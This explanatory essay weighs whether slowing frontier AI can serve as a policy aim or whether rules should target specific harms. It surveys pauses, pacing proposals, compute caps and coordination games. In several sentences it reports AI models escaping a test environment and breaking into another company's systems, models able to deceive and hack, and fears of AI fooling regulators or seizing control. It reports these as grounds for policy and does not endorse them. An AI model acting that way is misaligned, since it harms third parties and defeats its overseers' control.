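# Whether slowing AI progress can guide policy, or only regulating specific problems

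## What slowing AI and regulating specific problems mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Since 2022 a growing number of researchers, and by 2026 some of the people who run those companies, have argued that the work is going too fast and that somebody, probably governments, should slow it down. Many of their opponents also want to regulate AI, but through laws against particular harms.

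The practical question is whether legislators can use the goal of slowing frontier AI to decide which bill to pass, or whether they need a specific problem to decide. Suppose a committee is considering four bills. The first would cap the computing power a company may use to train a single model. The second would ban new data centres. The third would impose an additional tax on AI companies' revenue. The fourth would require companies to test how much each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that fails.

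All four bills would probably slow frontier AI a little, so a legislator whose goal is to slow it has some reason to vote for all of them. A colleague who fears biological weapons has a reason to vote for the testing bill and perhaps the cap, but would want to hear much more before voting for the tax. She also has no basis for deciding how to vote if the real danger is one nobody on the committee thought of.

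### The basic terms

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting, step by step, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to serve users is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, the computing power of specialised chips, as do the experiments engineers run to learn how to improve the next model. Compute is one of three things behind the recent advance of AI, along with better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by more than 100 experts. Compute is also the easiest of the three for a government to control, because customs officers can count chips and stop them at a border but cannot do the same with ideas.

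Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds up. A chatbot that tidies an engineer's code falls far short of this. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) describes systems that take over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, with each generation potentially building the next faster than people could. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) separates "strong recursion", which is runaway AI progress, from a weaker kind in which AI-assisted research moves faster than institutions can respond. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was beginning to happen across the industry, including at his own company.

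The argument about slowing also needs a general distinction between an aim, a proxy and an instrument. On a street outside a school, for example, the aim is that fewer children get hurt. Average speed is a proxy, which the council pursues because it can measure speed every hour, while injuries are too rare for a monthly count to be very informative. Speed humps, cameras and fines are instruments. The proxy works well as long as whatever lowers speed also reduces injuries. A badly parked lorry that slows cars but hides children from drivers would improve the council's speed figures and make the street more dangerous.

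Delaying AI can be a goal in itself, a means to another goal, or a stand-in for one that is hard to measure. Hardly anyone wants delay for its own sake. Most advocates want time for something else, such as research on controlling AI systems, new laws or better defences against hackers. But someone who wants to lower risk and finds it hard to measure may end up counting months of delay instead. A general slowdown is slower AI progress pursued as an aim in itself, by whatever measure. Targeted regulation is a rule aimed at one identified harm or risk, and people judge it by its effect on that harm and by its cost.

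People who agree on the aim of a policy can still choose the wrong instrument. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a measure has to act on the layer of the industry where the risk arises and suit the kind of harm. For example, a limit on training new models does not reduce the danger from what people can do with a model already on sale.

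### Three ways of slowing dangerous AI

In December 2022, Katja Grace complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought. She wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She had no strong view on whether anyone should try any particular measure, but she argued that the first guess should be "probably" and that people had been too quick to give the usual answer, "of course not".

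She counted three things as slowing dangerous AI:

- a lower speed of AI progress in general, as would follow if funding for the field declined;
- a shift of effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes, as might follow if concern about very large models spread and people and money moved to other projects;
- a halt to categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which for some systems might mean a permanent end.

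Grace chose this broad a definition deliberately, to include both actions aimed directly at slowing AI and actions aimed at safety before some specific development, which slow progress as a consequence. Her examples range from declining to work on AI, to changing how scientists publish their results, to regulating the production and trade of chips.

Strictly speaking, only a fall in overall speed is a general slowdown. Moving effort away from risky work need not slow the field if the money goes to other AI research, and a government could cause this shift with grants, without prohibiting anything. Grace noted that people already took this idea seriously under the name "differential progress".

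Halting a category of work until someone shows it is safe resembles targeted regulation. Whoever proposes such a halt has to say which systems it covers, what danger they pose and what evidence would lift it, just as the drafter of an ordinary safety law would. Medicines regulators similarly keep a drug off the market until its maker has tested it. But under targeted regulation, a rule's costs count against it from the start, whereas a halt that lasts until there is strong confidence in safety could go on for decades at great expense without breaking its own terms. Someone who rejects "slow AI" as a slogan could still support much of what Grace meant by it.

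### From a six-month pause to pacing

A pause is a halt to some class of AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The best-known call for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 that gathered 31,810 signatures. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange it quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

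The letter said it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated that the pause would not apply to other research or to systems already on the market. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would then audit. The letter also asked for a good deal of regulation, including new regulatory authorities, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm that AI causes. When the six months ran out, the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) emphasized regulation in its headline.

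That same month, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. The blogger Scott Alexander sorted them into five camps in his summary of the debate, *Pause For Thought*.

A *simple pause* starts now and lasts a fixed time, as in the open letter. A *surgical pause* starts just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have advanced models to study, and lasts only as long as the leading developers' head start over less careful rivals. Under a *regulatory pause*, work on frontier models stops until a regulator exists that can examine them. David Manheim argued for this version and had in mind a regulator something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Supporters of a *total stop*, such as Rob Bensinger, expected AI to become capable of fooling any regulator,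 or too dangerous even to test. Nora Belrose wanted *no pause* and predicted that a pause would, among other things, move research to countries that had not joined.

These camps disagree about when a pause should begin and what would justify ending it, and a bill would have to specify both. Alexander also reported that the organisers found nobody to defend the simple pause, though many of the debaters had signed the letter that asked for it. By his account, the letter was a compromise between several positions, and they signed to show support for one or another of them. Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and thought many opponents were opposing something other than what supporters had in mind. A slogan can help a campaign by gathering signatures from people with incompatible plans and still give legislators little guidance on what to enact.

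Two years later, in September 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a differently structured statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is a conditional halt in Grace's sense, and it applies to a named class of system with no fixed end date.

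The vocabulary changed in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few sentences. It said that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". It also said that every company and country was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to set a pace for all of them together. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

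On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, 1,386 people had signed. They included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The timing helped, because a week before the request OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

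The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented their request as a call to slow down. Some signatories wanted more than the text asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

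Since then, people have used "pacing" to mean choosing and enforcing a rate of frontier progress without halting it. The term is newer than "pause", and its meaning is not much more settled. A week after the statement, *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defined pacing as controlling when developers, in the United States alone or across the world, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. A long enough pause would satisfy this definition, because it concerns only when those AIs arrive. In November, Leicht defined pacing as choosing how fast development goes, faster when security is keeping up and slower when it is not, and contrasted it with a pause. He thought nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice. He also separated it from safety legislation, since a person could want models to pass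 safety tests and see no need to control the pace, or could oppose such tests and favour pacing because it gives defenders time to react.

Amodei's two essays moved the idea towards legislation. In September 2026 he called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that major developers backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. That month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported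 a finding that his company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before.

Other writers think speed is the wrong subject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming something like a separate species. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, want a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who favours strict frontier rules, treats deepfakes, content labels and child safety as ordinary business in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

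### The three positions

Some people think governments should make slowing frontier AI development a goal in itself. Others say that "slow AI" is too general a goal to help governments choose between policies, and that it leads people to support measures regardless of their downsides. They think governments should regulate specific harms, considering each case on its merits. A third group, prominent since July 2026, tries to write precise rules for the pace of development.

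## The case for slowing as an aim of policy

Four arguments support making slower AI progress an aim in itself. They do not depend on one another. Someone who thinks companies race too fast, for example, may still doubt that extra time would do any good.

### One cause behind many risks

People fear AI for different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists economic upheaval from rapid automation, wars that start because a new capability has undermined deterrence, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police-state surveillance. They think the worst outcome would be AI systems that take control from humanity and probably cause its extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades.

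Most of these dangers grow as models become more capable and shrink as safeguards such as monitoring systems and vaccine stocks improve. If capability is also growing faster than the safeguards, the widening gap is a common cause of these dangers. A government that slows capability growth narrows the gap for all of them, including dangers nobody has thought to list. Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly because they fear losing control of AI, but they expect it to help with unemployment and misuse too. Nobody can draft a targeted rule for a technology that does not exist yet, and they think superintelligence could open up whole new classes of technology, at least one of which would be catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

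In 2022, Grace responded to people who had told her that regulators know too little about advanced AI to regulate it well. She argued that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work, just as breaking a car takes less than fixing one. Her impression was that clumsy regulation usually slows many things at random, which is enough if the aim is only to slow a broad area of activity.

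The argument is strong for loss of control and fairly strong for biological weapons, since each new generation of models could make both more dangerous. It is weaker for harm from models already on sale, because a slowdown would not withdraw them. It may fail for concentration of power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith guesses that the other risks of AI generally strengthen the case for restraint, but he is unsure about concentration of power because some ways of restraining AI would put its development into fewer hands.

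### Time for several kinds of work at once

Slowing AI progress by a year gives safety researchers, legislatures and regulators another year to work, and the public another year to debate. Nobody has to decide beforehand which of these will matter most.

Grace accepted that even huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years, but thought this could well be worth the effort. One year is eight billion person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that time well for the delay to be worthwhile. Relations between countries change often, so a delay could help if the main obstacle is a government that will not cooperate. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did about Covid in February 2020, and a public that has gained one year may demand more.

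Zach Stein-Perlman, another researcher on AI strategy, argued in 2023 that delaying powerful AI reduces the risk of catastrophe, at current margins, in expectation and with all else equal. The last condition is hard to meet, because a slowdown could affect many other things. He listed some twenty, including which companies lead, how far China trails the West, and how suddenly developers could scale up once a limit ended. He also thought a month of delay was worth more late in AI development, when researchers have powerful models to study.

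Dario Amodei changed his mind for much the same reason. He wrote that in 2023 he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to work on their alignment, meaning whether they reliably pursued what their makers intended, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 models could act coherently, deceive and hack, so researchers had something to examine. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used it for alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wanted the technology used.

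This became urgent for him because recursive self-improvement had sped AI up drastically since about the summer and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The attack had a similar effect on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

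Grace and Amodei disagree less than their dates suggest. Amodei's objection to slowing in 2023 applies to alignment research, which needs capable models to work on, but not to writing a law, training inspectors or negotiating with China. People could have started all of those while GPT-4 was the newest model. But someone who cares mostly about alignment should want the delay to come late, and would have gained little from the six-month pause the open letter asked for.

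Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the possibility that people will run out of time. He argues that if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only when someone restrains AI development, then a person who rejects all restraint is saying, about those scenarios, "our plan is to die". He sets aside people who consider such scenarios unrealistic, since the argument doesn't apply to them. For everyone else, it supports having the ability to slow down, which is a weaker conclusion than that AI development should slow down today.

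### Competition makes everyone go too fast

Economists call it a market failure when firms that each act sensibly produce a result that is worse for everyone. The leading AI company keeps the revenue from its lead, while everyone shares the danger if it makes a serious mistake. A company that slows down alone loses customers and falls behind as its rivals keep advancing. So each company may go faster than it would if it could count on its rivals to slow down too. If that is right, the speed itself is the market failure, and a government has grounds to correct it before anyone knows which harm it will lead to.

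The employees who signed the July statement described their own companies in these terms, and company leaders later backed Amodei's call to slow down. People who admit they are going too fast are more credible than an outside critic with a theory, though the admission is easy to make. Anthropic has reportedly sped up, but a company would do that whether it was trapped in a race or did not mean what it said.

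Carlsmith sees domestic regulation as a natural way to slow AI, since a basic job of the state is to solve coordination problems that private actors cannot. There is no state to do this between countries. Grace used simple game theory to answer the common objection that China would carry on.

She imagined two players who each decide whether to build a weapon. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice, which makes this an arms race. Then she changed the game so that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose ten units in a catastrophe. A player whose rival builds should still build, for an expected loss of six units instead of ten. But if the rival holds back, a player loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.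 If both are holding back, neither has a reason to start building, even without a treaty.

Grace acknowledged making up the numbers. If the chance of catastrophe is low enough, the game turns back into an arms race. Carlsmith reaches the same structure with different figures and compares it to a stag hunt, a game in which people do best by cooperating, but only if they trust the others to cooperate too. He adds that a player who does not believe in the danger will rush ahead whatever the others do.

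What a government should do depends on whether it is in an arms race or a stag hunt. In an arms race, it has to penalise whoever goes faster. In a stag hunt, letting each side verify that the other has slowed down might be enough, and a single company could even slow down first. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capabilities research, invites others to do the same, and resumes training if they do not.

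At most, this shows that companies are developing AI faster than they would if they chose a speed together. That speed might still be too fast for the public, or slower than the public would like, so the argument doesn't establish how much slower AI development should go.

### An aim that people with different fears can share

A trade unionist worried about jobs, a bishop worried about human dignity and a computer scientist worried about extinction might all prefer AI to advance more slowly, even though they would struggle to write a bill together. If they wait until they agree on every detail, they will probably do nothing. A common aim lets them press for action now and argue about the details later.

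There is some evidence that such coalitions form. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from left and right. Scher and colleagues hope for similar support from people who want a halt but do not share MIRI's fear of losing control.

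Grace thought a shared attitude could do much to slow AI progress without any central agreement. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, although she thought it could make a country more competitive and knew of no explicit agreement among countries to avoid it. If many governments came to see fast AI development as reckless, each might pass its own laws, and together these could slow development even if they differed.

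Still, a coalition that agrees on the aim must eventually agree on a first measure. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and steps that build confidence between countries, then adding restrictions as political support grows.

### Whether anyone can hold back a valuable technology

All four arguments depend on people being able to slow technology, and many who dismissed slowing thought technology would advance whatever people decided. Grace answered with a list of technologies that people have slowed or abandoned out of concern for safety or ethics, despite what she guessed was substantial economic value. The list includes nuclear energy, genetic modification of food, geoengineering and much medical research. She also noted that useful discoveries can go undeveloped for years even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody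 seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

She also doubted that people were as hard to persuade as her colleagues assumed. The median machine-learning researcher surveyed already put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%, and strangers she talked to, including a driver in Santiago, were often worried too.

Grace's list shows that societies can slow a technology, but some of its examples are not encouraging. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She herself wrote of "probably-excessive caution".

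### What each would slow, and until when

The people who make these arguments want quite different things. The AI Futures Project gave its current position in December 2026 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland welcomed Amodei's proposals but said they did not go far enough.

| Who | What they would slow | For how long | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
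| Grace | AI progress in general, or its riskier parts | Perhaps a couple of years, possibly much longer | No single condition; some systems perhaps never |
| Amodei | The rate at which frontier models improve, while training continues | He hopes for an extra year or two | Companies have had time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | AI research and development, with a pause as soon as possible and then an international slowdown | Many years | People know with high confidence how to build dangerous AI safely |
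| Scher and colleagues, at MIRI | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence, worldwide | Possibly decades | Alignment researchers have a record of success over years, and controls on misuse are strong |

Most of the difference comes from how hard each of them thinks alignment is. Amodei believes people can build AI safely if they make the right choices. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

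The length of the delay then determines who has to agree to it. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Scher and colleagues estimated about six months. So the United States might manage the lower end of Amodei's range alone, but a delay of many years would require China's agreement. Amodei wants international coordination but rejects a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

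In August, members of the AI Futures Project had disagreed about whether to start aggressive pacing immediately. Some thought it would clearly be good, while others expected it to make little difference or help only slightly. The plan they had published that summer, *AI 2040*, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The mathematician Olle Häggström would also go further than Amodei. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he complains that Amodei's plan is like driving somewhat slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

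The MIRI agreement is the most exact of these proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers get around the limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

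Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable, and because they expect enforcement to become harder as chips spread. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

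### The comparison with carbon emissions

Governments have sometimes written a general aim into law, and cutting carbon emissions is probably the best example. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 committed the country to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below the 1990 level by 2050, and Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. The Act did not specify which floods or heatwaves it would prevent. The case for such a target resembles the argument from a common cause, since lower emissions reduce both the climate damage that scientists have predicted and damage that nobody has.

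The aim was usable because people could count emissions. The unit is a tonne of carbon dioxide, and scientists convert other gases into it by how much they warm the planet. The baseline is a past year with known emissions. Governments can then set a price, as Sweden has done with a carbon tax since 1991, or a cap, as the European Union has done since 2005 by issuing a limited number of tradable permits. A minister choosing between a subsidy for heat pumps and a tax on petrol can compare how many tonnes each would save and the cost per tonne.

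Advocates of slower AI have proposed units for measuring its progress. Scher and colleagues count training operations, but they report that the number needed to reach a given level of capability falls to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a developer who stayed under a fixed cap could train a model that would take 27 times as many operations today. Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring capability more directly, with an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They list both caps and taxes among the ways to enforce a pace.

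A baseline is harder to set for AI progress than for emissions. Britain knows roughly what it emitted in 1990, but showing that a law delayed AI by a year requires knowing when AI would have arrived without it. In August, median forecasts within the AI Futures Project for when AI will fully automate software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030, a spread longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

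A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage wherever it is emitted, so governments can look for the cheapest tonnes to cut. The value of a month's delay in AI progress depends on when it happens. Lifland and colleagues value a month far more once AI is doing most AI research, because speed is more dangerous then and the AI systems can help with safety work. A law that counted every month equally would encourage officials to seek delays early, when companies have less to lose by waiting.

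## The objection that slowing is too general to choose between policies

An aim can guide policy only if it ranks the options. A legislator choosing between several bills needs to know which would best serve her aim, but their ranking under "slower AI" depends on what each bill slows, for whom, when and for how long. Two people who both want slower AI can therefore vote in opposite ways on the same bill without either making a mistake.

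This objection doesn't settle whether slowing AI would be good, so people who find the arguments for slowing persuasive can accept it, and some do. Carlsmith, who takes those arguments seriously, thinks the hard questions are whether particular forms of restraint are feasible and desirable in practice.

### What it takes to rank options

A health department that wants fewer children to catch measles can compare a vaccination drive that would prevent 900 cases with a poster campaign that would prevent 40. The aim doesn't determine how much to spend, or what to do if the drive takes nurses away from other patients. But fewer cases are better in every town and every year, so the department can at least rank its options.

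Slower progress is not better in every part of AI. Most people who want a slowdown would like models to take longer to become good at designing viruses, but hardly any would like researchers to take longer to learn to catch a lying model. Both are AI progress, and a single measure may slow both.

Describing a measure's effect takes several numbers, because it may delay the best American models, the best Chinese models, safety research, and ordinary uses such as translation or drug discovery by different amounts. A measure that causes more delay than another on every count plainly slows AI progress more. If it causes more delay on some counts and less on others, somebody has to decide how much each count matters.

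Suppose (the numbers are invented) that American companies lead Chinese ones by eight months. Measure A delays only the American companies, by six months. Measure B delays only the Chinese companies, by twelve months. B causes twice as much total delay, but the most capable model in the world arrives six months later under A and on schedule under B. The American lead shrinks to two months under A and grows to twenty under B. Someone who fears that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it has a reason to prefer A, provided the closer race doesn't make everyone more reckless. Someone who mainly fears the Chinese government will prefer B. These two people could agree that AI progress should be slower and still choose different measures, because they want the delay for different purposes.

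### Six measures that slow AI

Real measures differ in more ways than this. The table compares six measures that would each slow some part of AI. The entries are judgements about each effect's likely direction, and the details of a bill could change several of them.

| Measure | Whom it slows | Frontier capability | Safety research | Ordinary benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Developers in the countries that cannot buy the chips, chiefly China | Little direct effect on the leading American models | Slower in China; American researchers may gain time if their companies use the lead to go slower | Fewer and dearer services in the countries affected |
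| Ban on new data centres | Everyone who needs compute in the country with the ban | Slower once existing centres are full, unless the work moves abroad | Slower, since it competes for the same scarce chips | Large losses, as services become dearer or run short |
| Heavy copyright damages for training data | Developers who cannot afford licences | Perhaps a modest delay, since rich companies can buy data or generate it | Harder for universities that train their own models | Dearer models, but more money for authors |
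| Compute cap on training | The few companies that train the largest models | Slower, until better algorithms make up the difference | More compute, but weaker models to study | More compute for existing services; later arrival of new ones |
| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Companies that use AI to build its successors | Anything from a slight delay to a long one, depending on the wait | May gain, if safety researchers can use the new model at once | Almost no loss at first |
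| Licensing of medical AI | Makers of tools for diagnosis and treatment | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Safer tools, but patients wait longer for them |

Four people could all honestly sign a petition for slower AI and still favor different policies. A doctor worried about wrong diagnoses would put licensing first and might have no opinion on the rest. A novelist whose books companies have used without payment would choose the copyright damages. Someone afraid of runaway self-improvement would choose the compute cap or a long waiting period, and would get nothing from licensing. Someone afraid of Chinese dominance would want the export controls, and might consider a cap that bound only American companies worse than no law.

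The aim of slowing AI could still rank measures if we added up all the AI progress each would prevent and preferred the largest total, but this has the odd result of counting the loss of useful AI in a measure's favour. The data-centre ban would probably rank first. In an August 2026 study of automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warned that such a ban would slow AI research and also prevent people from using new AI resources to solve other problems. The same chips can train a frontier model and help a chemist, and the ban would remove both uses.

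A better version would count only delay to the most capable models. That rules out medical licensing and makes the export controls look weak. The second result is surprising, because advocates of slower development often support the controls. Amodei wants to slow American companies while keeping chips from China, and Mowshowitz backs three chip bills: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Controls that widen the American lead make it easier for American companies to slow down without being overtaken. But they would equally help a president who wanted to win the race at full speed, so whether they delay the most capable models depends on how the lead is used.

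IFP also wants stronger chip controls so that the United States has more time to manage automated research. In the same recommendations, it asks Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America and get enough electricity for them. These requests are consistent if the worry is that AI systems will speed up their own development before anyone can control the result, since a country with more chips can still decide which research to run on them. They would seem contradictory to a reader who knew only that IFP wanted to prepare for slowing AI.

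Even the direction of an effect can depend on a policy's details. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to improve its models' capabilities. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. In a milder illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The frontier would move more slowly, but customers would get far more AI. A cap that forbade large training runs and let companies leave the spare chips idle would slow the frontier without this benefit.

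The effect of a waiting period depends almost entirely on its length. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested perhaps nine months, almost twenty times as long as Anthropic's wait. A waiting period therefore can't be meaningfully ranked above a compute cap unless its length is specified.

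How people use a delay can matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times reported that this helped the company move staff towards security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A chip shortage that held up the same model for six weeks might have delayed the security work too.

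### "With no specifics"

Scott Alexander noticed this problem before there were many bills to argue about. He wrote *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022) because every few weeks someone published an essay saying that people should try to slow AI. The essays had "no specifics, everyone agreed with them, and nothing got done". He wanted to move the discussion forward by setting out the different opinions. By March 2023 he was complaining that people were still writing the same essays and now blamed him for the inaction. He told his readers to stop citing him as an authority against slowing AI, because he wasn't against it.

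The complaint is unfair to Grace, whose essay appeared between Alexander's post and his complaint. She listed about ten kinds of action, from persuading funders to withdraw to having AI companies publish less research that helps their rivals. But she gave no method for choosing among them, and the publishing item shows why one is necessary. IFP recommends that frontier companies publish more about the science of AI, including how models improve with more resources. Grace was thinking about research that speeds up competitors. IFP thinks the leading companies already know most of the general science, so publishing it would give little away and would help outsiders anticipate problems. Both want to make fast AI less dangerous, but their recommendations on publication conflict. Choosing between them requires finding out how much rivals learn from published work and how much outside researchers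 can do with it, and the aim of slowing AI doesn't help answer either question.

Stein-Perlman's list of about twenty variables is the most thorough attempt to work out how one slowdown can differ from another. Some of these differences can make a slowdown harmful. A measure that restricts careful companies more than careless ones gives the careless ones the lead. If a measure slows the leading company until several others catch up, more companies will be making dangerous decisions, under more pressure. A longer wait for powerful AI also leaves more time for people to misuse weaker systems, or for great powers to go to war, before powerful AI could help prevent either.

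Timing is one of his variables, and a reader commenting on Grace's essay thought the word "slow" was actively misleading about it. The reader preferred to talk about laying the groundwork for slowing down later, and guessed that a year of studying advanced AI might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as a year of studying the models available at the time. Someone who accepts that guess could prefer a law that takes effect later to one that takes effect immediately, even if the immediate law causes more delay.

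A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that slowing AI is valuable if and only if safety research does not slow down with it. The commenter was confident that the American government could obstruct AI development with red tape and many compliance officers, but had no faith that it would leave safety research unobstructed.

The "only if" goes too far. Suppose a law made all AI research, including safety research, take twice as long. When a given model arrived, researchers would know no more about safety than they would have without the law. But legislators would have had twice as long to pass laws, and hospitals twice as long to prepare for a man-made epidemic. Someone who expects laws and preparation to provide most of the protection could still want the delay. The comment is right, though, that slowing everything is worth much less than it sounds.

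### Slower than what?

Campaigners for slower AI progress don't agree on what it should be slower than. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, expects AI to accelerate sharply once it does its own research. He wants that acceleration temporarily reduced, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball thinks most of the signatories he knows want the same. In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta telling them to pause development. A law that held progress at its 2026 rate would slow AI far more than Ball wants and far less than Sanders does. Amodei is closer to Ball, and promised in September that progress "will still seem fast".

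Leicht argued in November that changing the word from "pausing" to "pacing" had not solved the problem, since "no one knows what that means" or how to do it. Opponents could therefore accuse supporters of wanting things they didn't want, and supporters could claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver. He thought it was much easier to endorse pacing frontier AI development than to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it.

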